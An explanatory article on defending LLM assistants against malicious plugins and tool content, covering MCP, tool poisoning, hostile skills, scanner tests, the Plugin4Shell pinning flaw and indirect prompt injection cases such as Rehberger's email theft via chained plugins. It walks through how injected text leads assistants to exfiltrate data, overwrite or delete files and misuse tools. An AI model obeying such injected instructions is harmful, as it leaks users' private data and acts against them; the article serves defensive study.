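# Malicious-content filtering in chat plugins and tool-using LLM assistants

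## How chat assistants use plugins and tools, and where malicious content gets in

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models (LLMs), programs that continue a text one piece at a time. An LLM alone can only produce text, so the assistant needs tools to look up a flight, read a mailbox or post a message. Tools are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model calls them. Outside companies supply many of them as add-ons under changing names, including plugins, GPT actions, connectors, apps, MCP servers and skills. "Plugin" is the oldest name and serves as the general word for all of these add-ons.

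Every plugin can let text written by a stranger reach the model and let the user's private data leave. Malicious-content filtering controls what passes in both directions. It uses filters, which label content or actions as malicious or benign and then block, remove or flag the malicious ones, and restrictions that limit the damage when a filter misses something.

### The tool loop

Most of what can go wrong follows from the way a single tool call works. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting assistants to tools, gives a convenient example. In MCP's vocabulary the assistant's software is the client and the plugin's side is the server. The client first asks the server which tools it offers. The server returns a list in which each entry has a name, a description in plain language and a schema, meaning a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts. One example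 in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification, is a weather tool. Cut down to its essentials, the entry looks like this:

```
name:         get_weather
description:  Get current weather information for a location
arguments:    location (text)
```

The client puts this tool description in front of the model together with the user's message. Suppose the user wants to know whether to take an umbrella in New York. The model has to work out from the description that the tool is relevant, and it then writes a tool call:

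```
tool:      get_weather
location:  New York
```

The model has run nothing at this point. It has written a few words in an agreed format. The client recognises the format and sends the request to the server, which does the work on its operator's machines and sends back a tool result:

```
72°F, partly cloudy
```

The client adds the result to the text the model has already read, and the model continues from there. It may answer the user or write another tool call, and a long task can repeat this loop many times.

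*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) describes much the same sequence for the first ChatGPT plugins. Two details matter for security. First, each plugin had one description for the user and another for the model. These were separate fields and could differ, though the travel site Kayak's plugin used the same wording in both. Second, except for a few steps such as logging in, users and plugins interacted only through the model, so users saw only what the model passed on.

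MCP adds other channels through which malicious content can enter. A server may change its list of tools over time. A tool result may contain images, audio, links or whole documents as well as text. When a call fails, the client should pass the server's error message to the model so that the model can correct itself and retry. Error messages are therefore also outside text that the model reads and acts on.

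The model receives the provider's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and the tool results as a single text. The software inserts markers to show where each part begins, and providers train their models to give some parts more authority than others. These measures make it likely that the model will treat a tool result as material to work on, but they don't guarantee it. A database can receive a command and its values through separate channels, so that a value never runs as a command. An LLM has no such separation, so it may follow an instruction in a tool result regardless of who wrote it.

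In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu write that early attacks could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article to include instructions for visiting AI agents. Models with no training in such a hostile setting would often obey. This is called indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in outside content so that an assistant does what the attacker wants instead of what the user asked. When the instructions are in a tool description, the attack is called tool poisoning, and it can work even if the model never calls the tool.

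### From ChatGPT plugins to the 2026 revision of MCP

OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT in March 2023, and Iqbal and colleagues examined 268 of them that summer. Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT configured for one purpose, then replaced plugins, using "actions" with a similar structure. Timms's *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* (2026) reports that OpenAI shut down the original plugins on April 9, 2024. Anthropic released MCP as open source in November 2024 (McCaffrey, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, 2026). ChatGPT's connectors were renamed "apps" on December 17, 2025, according to Drio's *What Are ChatGPT Apps?*, which cites OpenAI's help pages. On the same day, OpenAI opened its app directory to outside developers and asked them for MCP connection details (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). A Plugin Directory replaced the App Directory in July 2026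 (Tech Dev Notes, *ChatGPT Web*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives December 11, 2026 as the standard retirement date for custom GPTs.

A ChatGPT plugin today is a package that can contain an MCP server, skills, or both, according to OpenAI's *Plugin architecture*. A skill is a folder with a file of written instructions and, where needed, scripts and reference material. Skills are hard to filter because they are meant to instruct the model, so a filter that looks for instructions where only data belongs can't separate malicious skills from legitimate ones. Plugin distribution has also widened. Workspace administrators can import a marketplace, a catalogue of plugins, from a GitHub repository and have it sync every day, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, so a plugin can change after an administrator has reviewed it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports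 that Claude's connectors directory lists more than 950 MCP servers.

The MCP revision of July 28, 2026 changed where some of the security work happens. In earlier versions, a client and server began with a handshake and could keep a session, which let the server treat later requests as a continuation of the first. The revision removed both the handshake and sessions. Each request is now independent and includes its own protocol version and client capabilities. A server that has to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, returns a handle, a short string that the model passes back as an argument in the next call. In the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the maintainers explain that they prefer this to hidden session state because the model can see the handle and pass it from one tool to another.

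That visibility is also the main complaint against the change. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that a handle is only a string in the conversation, so anyone who can plant or read text there can plant or steal a handle, and that a stolen handle works as a valid credential. But for servers that identify their callers, the Model Context Protocol specification's guidance treats a handle as "a name, not a capability" and says the server should check on every call whether the caller may use it. The Agentic AI Foundation gives developers the same advice. With that check, a stolen handle is of little use by itself, but the check does not help if an injection leads the user's own assistant to misuse a handle that the user legitimately holds.

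Kale's description fits servers that skip the check and servers with no authentication, where anyone who holds the handle can use it. For these servers, the specification can only recommend handles that are hard to guess and that expire. It is unclear how common such servers are. Kale cites an April 2026 scan by the security firm Censys that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet, and notes that the protocol does not require authentication by default, but that figure does not show how many lack authentication. Nwodo and Garg (2026) describe the problem more mildly, saying that sessions were not the source of identity or authorization in every system, but that teams can no longer rely on an earlier connection to supply context for a later request.

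Other parts of the revision tighten security. Before an assistant can reach a user's account, an authorization server issues a code that the client exchanges for access. A client that uses several such servers could send one server's code to another by mistake. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients must now compare the issuer's name, when the response includes one, with the issuer they have on record, and they must not reuse one authorization server's credentials at another. Requests sent over the web also carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway in a company's network can block a tool by name without reading the request body. An official extension, MCP Apps, lets servers show interactive pages inside the chat. According to the release-candidate announcement from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, the client displays these pages in a sandbox, a restricted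 frame, and actions that start there go through the same consent steps as any other tool call.

These changes control who may call what and with which credentials, but the model still receives instructions and outside content as a single stream of text. An instruction injected into that stream can therefore trigger a call through a client that is authorized to make it.

### Who wrote the malicious content

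Three situations need separating, because a defence that works in one can be useless in another.

A legitimate plugin can return malicious content. A mail plugin, for example, will deliver an attacker's message along with the rest of the user's mail. Reviewers who inspect the plugin won't find a fault, because it is working correctly. The defence therefore has to act on the content as it arrives or on what the model does next.

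A plugin can itself be hostile. Its developer controls the description, the server and every result, and may not need to trick the model, because the assistant sends data to the plugin in normal use. Iqbal and colleagues noted that the model could add details the user had not typed, such as country and state, to a plugin request. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, apps may now receive relevant context from the conversation and, if the user has turned memory on, from stored memories. Vetting before installation matters most against hostile plugins. An honest plugin can also become hostile, and Iqbal and colleagues assumed that an outsider might take over any party in the system. They also warned that many of the risks they found could come from bugs or careless design.

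The user can also intend harm, for instance by asking the assistant to send fraudulent messages to strangers with a mail tool. No one is deceiving the assistant in that case, and an approval prompt, which asks the user to confirm an action, doesn't help because the user will confirm. The provider has to judge the request and the resulting tool calls by its own rules.

### Source and sink

Security engineers analyze attacks that turn an assistant against its user in terms of sources and sinks, a distinction borrowed from the analysis of ordinary software. A source is a place where an attacker can influence the system. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous under that influence, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool. OpenAI applies this analysis to ChatGPT. An attacker needs both a source and a sink. If an assistant reads malicious web pages but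 cannot send information out, it may give a wrong answer, but it will not leak the user's emails. Outsiders also have no way to influence an assistant that reads only text its user wrote, even if it has wide powers.

With an honest mail plugin, the source is the mailbox and the sink is usually another tool. With a hostile plugin, one tool call may be enough for an attack, because the arguments go straight to the attacker's server. Identifying sources and sinks helps little against a malicious user, who doesn't need a covert way to influence the assistant.

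Shadwell and Spânu use the distinction to argue against relying on input filters alone. A common recommendation is an "AI firewall", a classifier between the assistant and the outside world that sorts incoming text into attacks and ordinary content. They report that such systems do not usually catch fully developed attacks, which have come to resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on people. Detecting one is then about as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it. They compare the assistant to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The company expects some customers to fool the worker, so it caps the refunds. This is a vendor's account of its own design, and it includes no measured comparison of the two approaches. Even without that comparison, a limit on the sink still works when the filter at the source has failed.

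### An inbox with one hostile message

Suppose a user has connected an assistant to a mailbox and the web, and asks it to summarise the inbox, which includes a message written by an attacker. The assistant calls the mail tool, which returns the messages as a tool result. The attacker's text is now in the model's context, along with the user's request and notes from colleagues.

A malicious email can look ordinary. OpenAI published one that outside researchers had used against ChatGPT in 2025. It was written as a routine follow-up on a company restructuring, with ordinary errands mixed in, and included a claim that the assistant already had permission to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. The attack relied on the model accepting that claim even though it came from the material the model was meant to analyse. In testing, it worked half the time with one specific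 user request for deep research on the day's emails. This kind of attack is called exfiltration when it succeeds, because it sends private data to someone who should not have it. The user may still receive a good summary.

Defences can act at seven points on the message's path.

| Point on the path | What happens there | What can act |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | The user chooses a mail plugin and grants it access | Store review, narrow permissions |
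| Descriptions load | The model reads what the mail and web tools do | Checks for planted instructions and later changes |
| Result arrives | The attacker's message enters with the others | Filters that flag or remove hostile text |
| Model decides | The model summarises the message or obeys it | Training, designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions |
| Call is ready | A web request may carry private data | Checks on the arguments, approval prompts |
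| Tool runs | A server or script carries out the call | Sandboxes, the server's own access controls |
| Answer appears | The summary may contain a link or an image | Checks on links, limits on what the page can load |

MCP divides these duties unevenly between servers and clients. The specification requires servers to validate their inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. Its rules for clients are mostly recommendations. Clients should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the arguments before making a call, and validate results before passing them to the model. A hostile server can ignore its obligations. The mail server in the inbox example is not malicious, but it has little basis for telling a false claim of authority from a true one, so protection depends heavily on client checks that the protocol leaves optional.

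Approval prompts also depend on the user's settings. ChatGPT can ask before every use of an app, or allow read actions or low-risk actions without asking. For some eligible apps or accounts, it can allow every supported action, which OpenAI describes as carrying elevated risk. These settings affect only when ChatGPT asks, so a user who turns off the prompts leaves the mail connection with the same access and loses a chance to notice the web request.

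Malicious content can reach the assistant while the user is away. ChatGPT can start a task when a new Gmail message arrives, so an attacker can choose when the assistant reads a malicious email. If an action in that task requires approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it. Otherwise, any safeguard has to stop the attack without human review.

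## Malicious plugins and how plugin stores vet them

A malicious plugin is easiest to stop before anyone installs it, and that is mainly the job of the store that lists it. A store can set rules for developers, scan code and descriptions, and restrict users to a reviewed version. The 2023 study of ChatGPT plugins shows the problems stores faced.

### ChatGPT's plugin store in 2023

Iqbal and colleagues drew up a catalogue of possible attacks and checked real plugins against it. They began with attacks already known from websites, phones and smart-home devices, and kept those that a plugin, a user or the platform could carry out. They found more using attack trees, diagrams that start from an attacker's goal and branch into the ways of reaching it. As they worked, they added new attacks suggested by real plugins and revised the entries for attacks that proved infeasible.

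For each plugin, they downloaded the manifest, which contains the plugin's name, descriptions and login details, and the specification of the requests its server accepted. They read these by hand, then installed the plugins that looked risky and used them through ChatGPT. They found 35 plugins that could harvest user data, 27 that could help someone take over a user's account on another service, and six that could take control of the ChatGPT session. Fourteen could capture every request on a topic, and 12 could capture requests meant for another plugin. The counts include any plugin that could do harm, whatever its developers intended.

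Some of the examples were mild. The description of AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product listings, included an instruction to reply in English. Once a user enabled it, ChatGPT replied in English to questions in other languages, even if the user never called the plugin. No one lost anything, but an attacker could have used the same method to collect the conversation. Expedia's description included an instruction, partly in capitals, to use its plugin for any travel question. When the researchers installed it beside two competing travel plugins, ChatGPT sent their travel questions to Expedia without asking which plugin they preferred.

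Two other plugins handled login credentials. ChatSSHPlug, which managed remote computers, asked users for a password or private key. PDF Exporter turned conversations into documents, and in the researchers' test it received login details from the conversation, although its privacy policy said it collected no personal information. The store also listed two copies of a plugin called Upskillr, with the same code but different developers. The researchers couldn't tell whether the apparent copy was malicious because its server did not respond.

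OpenAI required plugins to use encrypted connections, follow its content policy and ask for confirmation before requests that might change a user's data. It limited each plugin to communicating with the plugin's own root domain, and said it would remove plugins that changed. Iqbal and colleagues nevertheless called the review process frail. Part of their evidence was anecdotal. Online reports and some developers' experience suggested that OpenAI did not fully enforce even these rules.

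When the researchers disclosed their findings, OpenAI thanked them but decided that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers replied that the risk also fell on users and other plugins. At least one plugin developer told them that it had already reported its problem to OpenAI, the only party able to fix it, and that OpenAI had not fixed it.

Iqbal and colleagues suggested that platforms host plugin code themselves, as phone app stores do, and review each update before users get it. That has not happened for remote MCP servers, which their operators still host.

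### Hostile tool descriptions

AMZPRO's language instruction was a harmless instance of tool poisoning. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits Beurer-Kellner and Fischer of the security firm Invariant Labs with first showing, in 2025, how serious the attack is for MCP. The model reads the descriptions from all connected servers together, so one server's description can affect how the model uses another server's tools.

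In the simpler form of the attack, a hostile tool's description leads the model to call that tool. Li and colleagues studied a form in which the model never calls the hostile tool. Its description presents a call to a legitimate but powerful tool as a required first step, and the model makes that call. For example, a user might ask the assistant to read a file, and the assistant might instead overwrite a sensitive file using a file-writing tool from a legitimate server. Software that monitors calls to suspicious tools won't detect this, because only the legitimate tool ran.

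To test the attack, Li and colleagues had one language model write tool descriptions, a second judge whether they looked malicious, and a third act as the victim. The first model revised its descriptions after each round. They used the 548 cases that fitted this form of attack from MCPTox, a benchmark built on 45 working MCP servers. The attack succeeded 84.2% of the time on GPT-3.5-turbo, compared with 48.2% for the benchmark's hand-written descriptions. On DeepSeek-R1 the two rates were nearly the same, at 66.7% and 66.0%. On Qwen3-8b with its reasoning mode off, the attack succeeded only 7.4% of the time.

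Reasoning made the Qwen3 models easier to fool, raising the attack's success rate against Qwen3-32b from 28.8% to 69.9%. The attack succeeded less often against the largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, than against the 32-billion one, whether reasoning was on or off. This doesn't fit Li and colleagues' conclusion that vulnerability grows with capability. The models are now old and each setting was run only once, so the results are better evidence that the attack can work than of how often it would succeed against a current assistant.

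A description can also do harm without containing any instructions, by making a tool look like the right choice. Expedia's capital letters were a crude attempt at this. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a more dangerous version, in which the model both picks the hostile tool and fills in its arguments with the user's private context. A tool normally can't read the conversation and receives only the arguments the model sends, so the attacker has to get the model to include the private context in them. The ContextLeak descriptions do this by making the extra information sound necessary for the tool to work properly, as many honest descriptions also do.

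Jia and colleagues trained a small language model to write such descriptions, rewarding it when a test assistant chose the tool and passed on its context. In the prompt-stealing test, an assistant running Qwen-3-8B selected the hostile tool for 92% of simulated users, and the arguments it sent reproduced the prompts almost word for word. The descriptions also worked on models not used in the training. GPT-5.1, for example, chose the hostile tool 71% of the time in the same test.

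In a test on a real product, Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the hostile tool less often, in 22 of 100 cases. The hostile tool was one of 20 available, compared with a handful in most of the simulations, so the larger choice of tools, as well as the model, may have lowered the rate. When Claude Code chose the hostile tool, it still handed over most of the text the attack targeted.

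### Hostile skills and code

Skills give an attacker a more direct route because the model treats them as instructions to follow. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 adversarial skill files on two coding assistants. The files covered 11 categories of hostile behaviour from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do once inside a system. Between 95.5% and 96.1% of the attacks succeeded on Google's Gemini CLI, and between 71.6% and 74.0% on Qwen Code. The test did not measure how many such skills are in circulation.

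Plugins are getting easier to distribute. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Anysphere (maker of the coding tool Cursor) published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format for bundling skills and MCP server settings into one package. The format lets a developer write a plugin once for several assistants, which would help attackers as well as honest developers.

Many packages also contain programs. Red Hat (2026) points out that Claude Code plugins run outside any sandbox, with all the permissions of the user who installed them. A skill in the package can invoke a command, the command can call a script, and the script can contact an MCP server. The user approved only the installation, not the individual steps. Once a malicious script is running, it doesn't need to persuade the model of anything, so a description scanner doesn't help against it.

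A bug in the assistant can let even a remote server run code on the user's own machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) describes such a bug in OpenCode, a popular open-source coding assistant. When a Windows user logged in to an MCP server, OpenCode opened a web address supplied by the server, and a faulty component let Windows treat part of that address as a command. The login step relied on the server sending only an address. The security firm Pillar Security reported the bug in August 2026, and OpenCode's maker, Anomaly, fixed it on September 28 without publishing a security notice.

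Anomaly also told the researchers that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model, the set of attackers it commits to defending against. A software company can reasonably limit that set. But if the assistant's maker assumes that servers are safe, the store or the user must do all the work of finding malicious ones.

### Honest plugins that turn harmful

A server can also carry attacks when its operator is honest. Context7, an MCP server run by Upstash, gives coding assistants up-to-date documentation for software libraries. It let library maintainers attach "Custom Rules", advice to help an assistant understand the documentation. In early 2026, Noma Labs found that the server delivered these rules without filtering them, and named the flaw ContextCrush. Anyone with a GitHub account could register a library and send instructions to the assistants of developers who looked it up.

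Infosecurity Magazine reports that in Noma's tests, a poisoned entry led an assistant to send files of secret settings to an outside repository and then delete files on the developer's machine. The researchers disclosed the problem on February 18. Upstash began work on it the next day, and by February 23 it had added a step that cleans the rules, along with other safeguards. There is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw.

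ContextCrush is hard for a plugin store to catch because the affected server, Context7, had all the usual signs of trust. It had around 50,000 GitHub stars and more than 8 million downloads, its operator was legitimate, and its code worked as intended. A reviewer would have needed to ask where the server's text came from and who else could write it.

Updates create a similar gap, because a store's approval covers a plugin only as it was on the day of the review. A developer can build a following with a useful plugin before adding something hostile, or an attacker can take over the repository of a developer whom users already trust. The operator of a remote server can change a tool's description or behaviour without sending anything to the user's machine, so there may be no visible update at all.

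### From submission to signature

Vetting starts with submission rules and, in the better-run stores, human review. People are better than programs at judging some things, such as whether a developer really represents the company in the plugin's name, whether a weather tool needs the full conversation, and whether the plugin's purpose is acceptable at all. A custom GPT that openly offers to write scam messages does what its description says, so the store has to reject it for its stated purpose.

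Review protects only people who install plugins from a store that reviews them. Li and colleagues note that outside developers can publish MCP tools on public marketplaces and that the protocol has no unified security vetting. Xebia, a consultancy, describes a similar gap in the plugin system for GitHub Copilot's command-line assistant. A marketplace there is a GitHub repository with a file that lists plugins, and nobody reviews or signs the entries. Copilot comes with two marketplaces registered, but a user can add any other, including one from a new account that copies a real plugin's name with a small change. This is the same problem as with Upskillr, but Copilot's system has no central index to check for duplicates.

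If the store can get the plugin's code, it analyzes that next. Static analysis checks a program for known dangerous patterns without running it. Taint analysis, a common static method, marks data that an outsider could control and follows it through the program to see whether it reaches a risky operation, such as running a command. MCPScan, a scanner from the Chinese company Ant Group, uses two stages of taint analysis and can follow data across files. Dynamic analysis runs the program and monitors what it does.

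Both methods can fail in obvious ways. A program can behave harmlessly until it runs inside a real assistant with a real user's files, and Jia and colleagues cite earlier work in which existing scanners struggled with malicious behaviour that appears only then. With a remote server, the store may have no code to analyse. It can send test requests and study the replies, but the operator can change how the server replies once the plugin is in use.

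A plugin's description is always available because the model has to read it, so it is well suited to automated review, usually by another language model that labels the text as safe, suspicious or malicious. MCPScan has a separate stage for this. Reading descriptions takes little effort and works equally well for local and remote servers, so it would be the ideal way to catch hostile plugins if scanners could recognise them.

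A developer or store can attach a cryptographic signature to a package, and the assistant can then confirm who issued it and that nobody has altered the files since. This would stop a stranger from passing off a copy as the original, but not a hostile developer who signs his own work or an attacker who has stolen the developer's signing key. Xebia found neither signatures nor any attested record of origin in Copilot's plugin marketplaces.

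### How well description scanners work

Jia and colleagues tested MCPScan's description stage and three general prompt-injection detectors. PromptGuard, from Meta, is a small classifier trained on examples of attacks. DataSentinel gives a language model a secret key to repeat, adds the suspect text, and treats a failure to repeat the key as a sign that the model followed instructions in the text instead. PromptArmor prompts a reasoning model to judge whether the text is malicious. The researchers used 200 hostile tools made with ContextLeak and 200 benign ones, and repeated the test for each kind of private context the hostile tools targeted: the user's prompt, the conversation history and the list of installed tools.

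| Detector | Hostile tools missed | Benign tools wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99–100% | 1–2% |
| DataSentinel | 100% | 0–1% |
| PromptArmor | 97–100% | 0% |
| MCPScan, description stage | 100% | 1% |

The detectors did about as well as a program that labels every tool benign. Their low false-positive rates are not reassuring, because they rarely flagged anything. Jia and colleagues attribute the misses to the detectors looking for explicit orders or other text that resembles an injection. ContextLeak's descriptions read like ordinary documentation for a tool that needs a lot of information. They usually went undetected even though the attack's training did not reward avoiding detection.

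All the hostile tools in this test came from one method of attack, so the detectors may do much better against cruder descriptions. The tools' code was also harmless, which left MCPScan's code stages with nothing to find. A real attacker who distributed a local program would have to include code that sends the stolen text somewhere, and a code scanner might detect it. If the tool runs on a remote server, the call itself sends the text to the attacker's machine, and the description may be all a scanner can see.

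Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested two ways of detecting hostile tools. With the model o1-mini, Tencent's scanner AI-Infra-Guard caught 17.2% of the cruder, hand-written hostile descriptions and 1.0% of those their system had revised to look innocent. The other method, which they call Oracle, caught 77.4% of the hand-written set and 31.4% of the revised one. So a good detector can catch many attacks that aren't designed to evade it, but far fewer of those that are. Li and colleagues also report that detection improves when a stronger model reads the descriptions, so scanners built on current models may do better than these figures suggest.

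Developers can also train the assistant's own model to ignore manipulative descriptions, without using a scanner. Jia and colleagues tested three models that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection, all based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When the attack came after the user's prompt, the original model chose the hostile tool 43% of the time, compared with 8% for StruQ, 10% for SecAlign and 42% for Meta-SecAlign. Jia and colleagues attribute the improvements in StruQ and SecAlign mostly to damage to the models' ability to use tools, since both also became worse at using honest tools, particularly at filling in the arguments. But the original model picked the correct tool in only 18% of ordinary tasks, so the trade-off may be quite different in a model that is better at using tools.

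### Pinning and Plugin4Shell

Even if scanners miss hostile plugins and developers can change honest ones, a store can at least make sure that users run the version it reviewed. The usual method is pinning. Most plugin code is stored in git, which records every version of a set of files. Each recorded version, or commit, has a 40-character identifier that git computes from the contents, so any change to the files would produce a different identifier. After reviewing a commit, a marketplace puts the commit's identifier in the listing, and the assistant is supposed to install only that commit.

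On September 17, 2026, the security company AIR (also called Air Security) published a flaw it calls Plugin4Shell, which affected pinning in four coding assistants (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI). *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the assistants asked git for the pinned commit but never checked what they had received. Some hosting services allow a branch, which is a movable label for a line of work, to have a name that looks exactly like a commit identifier. When both exist, git can choose the branch. Whoever controlled the repository could then supply different code while the assistant reported that it had installed the reviewed version. Gemini CLI had a variant with the same outcome.

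The assistant requested a particular commit but did not check that it had received it. The mathematics behind the identifiers was sound, so the fix is small. After fetching the code, the assistant checks which commit it has and stops if that differs from the pinned one.

Automatic updates made the flaw worse. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, and each update repeats the faulty step. When a trusted marketplace moved a plugin's pin to a newer reviewed version, the substituted code could reach people who had already installed the plugin, without any action on their part.

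AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told the companies in June. Their responses differed a good deal.

| Assistant | Response | What it means for users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 | Updating closes the hole |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 | Updating closes the hole |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix when AIR published | Risk depends on where the plugin's code is hosted |
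| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring the product and will not fix it | Existing installations stay exposed |

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, disputes the extent of the problem. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports GitHub's claim that its platform already blocks branches and tags with names that imitate commit identifiers. AIR accepts that GitHub rejects such branch names, but answers that Copilot also installs plugins from repositories hosted elsewhere. Bitbucket and servers that companies run themselves allow these names. On these facts, GitHub's defence protects only the plugins hosted on GitHub, perhaps a large share of them, while a check inside Copilot would also protect those hosted elsewhere.

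Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to Antigravity, its newer assistant. Antigravity doesn't have the pinning system that the attack exploits, so it can't have this bug, but its users may still run unreviewed code.

AIR has also researched the rest of the route an attacker would need. It says that a plugin it built as an experiment spread to more than 26,000 agents before its removal. In separate work it calls SkillJacking, it reports that 925 skills in active use, reaching 134,000 agents, had been hijacked from their original maintainers. That count, if accurate, suggests that takeovers are already common among skills in use. However, these are the company's own figures, and AIR sells a marketplace and a filter that it says protected its customers from Plugin4Shell. Its claim that Plugin4Shell is the first supply-chain vulnerability in the world of AI agents is also hard to reconcile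 with ContextCrush, which came seven months earlier.

Sources differ on how much version pinning was in place. A month before AIR published, Red Hat wrote that Claude Code's plugin updates had no version pinning and no check on the contents, so anyone who reinstalled a plugin got whatever was in the repository at the time. Xebia similarly says that Copilot's install command doesn't let users choose a version. The accounts may describe different parts of the system, since AIR discusses pins in marketplace listings and Xebia discusses what a user can type. If so, a plugin without a marketplace pin was easier to subvert than anything AIR demonstrated, because an attacker who controlled its repository could replace the code and wait for the next installation or update.

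Pinning also works only for files that the assistant downloads. A remote MCP server's code stays on its operator's machine, so the client has no commit to compare. The client can save the approved tool descriptions and raise an alarm when they change, which would catch an instruction added after the review. This check would not detect a server that kept its descriptions but began to misuse the data it received.

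## Malicious instructions hidden in what a tool returns

Reviews, signatures and pinned versions all concern the plugin itself. They do nothing about the text a legitimate plugin returns, and strangers write much of that text. A browsing plugin, for example, returns whatever is on a page, including comments by people who don't own the site.

### The attack as defined in 2023

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing, for example a user trying to talk a chatbot out of its rules. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described an attacker who controls only some content that the assistant is likely to read, and has no access to the model, the plugin or the user's account. They named the attack indirect prompt injection.

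The attacker can put the text on a web page and wait, perhaps using search-engine tricks to make the page easier to find, or can email it to the target. In both cases the user's request is innocent and triggers the attack only because it makes the assistant read the attacker's text.

Greshake and colleagues sorted the possible harms into six classes by the attacker's aim rather than by technique, so that the list would still apply as techniques changed.

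| Class of harm | What the researchers demonstrated |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Bing Chat drew a user's real name out of them and put it in a link |
| Fraud | Bing Chat told the user that they had won a gift card and had to verify their account |
| Malware | Bing Chat recommended malicious links, and a test assistant emailed the injection to the user's contacts |
| Intrusion | A test assistant fetched fresh orders from the attacker's server, and another saved the injection in its memory |
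| Manipulated content | Bing Chat gave false summaries and denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize |
| Availability | Bing Chat timed out or searched for corrupted text, which made its answers useless |

The researchers tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which then ran on GPT-4. They put instructions in parts of web pages that a visitor wouldn't see, stored the pages on their own computer, and opened them in Microsoft's Edge browser, where a sidebar let the chatbot read the current page. They also built test assistants on GPT-4 and the older text-davinci-003, with mock tools for search, email, an address book and stored notes. These tools returned prepared content and could not reach any real system. Finally, they tried GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a programmer typed. Injections hidden in a software package could change its suggestions, but they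 worked much less well inside larger programs.

All of these systems are now obsolete. The tests showed that the attack was possible, but they provide little evidence of how often it would succeed against a current assistant. Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates, although they reported that their prompts often worked on the first attempt.

Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, a prompt meant to make the model ignore its rules, but the same kind of text worked when it came from a web page. Microsoft seemed to be filtering users' messages and the model's output, but not the web content the model received.

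The attackers' text also needed very little detail. In the test that extracted a name, the text gave the model a goal without specifying a method or scripting any questions. When the user asked about the next day's weather, Bing Chat answered, asked about the user's plans, learned that he was a journalist, and then asked whether he wrote under his real name.

### The first theft across two plugins

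In May 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the attack on real ChatGPT plugins. Willison, in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working demonstration he had seen of an injection that stole private data through those plugins. It involved WebPilot, which fetched web pages, and Zapier, which connected ChatGPT to a user's other accounts, including Gmail. The data moved in three steps:

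```
WebPilot:  the attacker's page enters the conversation
Zapier:    the user's latest email enters the conversation
WebPilot:  a summary of the email leaves in a web request
```

The user had asked only for the web page, but the page's text led the model to call Zapier and then to call WebPilot again with an address on the attacker's server. The model had included the summary in that address, so loading it sent the summary to the attacker's server.

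Neither plugin malfunctioned. The user had given Zapier access to the mailbox when installing it, and WebPilot loaded the address it received. The flaw was that one plugin's output could trigger another plugin without the user's consent. *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, calls this cross-plugin request forgery, after an older web attack in which a page makes a visitor's browser send requests the visitor never authorised. Both attacks exploit what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that an outsider tricks into misusing it.

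Rehberger first noticed the problem with Expedia's plugin, when text on a website led ChatGPT to search for flights. That wasted only a little time, but the same fault was serious with Zapier's plugin because it could act with the user's own access to mail, files and workplace chat.

OpenAI's confirmation rule for plugins covered only requests that might change a user's data. Reading an email or loading a page doesn't change that data, so the rule as worded would not have applied to either step of the theft.

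Zapier fixed the problem on its side by requiring an authenticated confirmation. If clicking a link in the chat were enough to confirm, an attacker already influencing the model could have the assistant follow that link. The fix protected Zapier's users, but other plugins still needed their own. Rehberger therefore also wanted ChatGPT to stop plugins from triggering each other by default, and to show users which plugin was about to run and what data it would receive.

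### The inbox, step by step

An attack through the inbox needs fewer steps than one through Rehberger's page, which had to trigger a second plugin before there was anything to steal. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the mail tool returns all the messages together, so the attacker's text and the private data arrive in the same tool result. The attacker then needs only one outgoing request containing some of that data.

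In the inbox example, the confirmation has to come before the web request, because that is the only step the user didn't ask for. Zapier's fix asked the user before the plugin acted on the mailbox, but here the user has just asked the assistant to read the mail and would naturally say yes. If the user has asked for research instead of a summary, even the web request may look normal, because the task involves visiting many sites.

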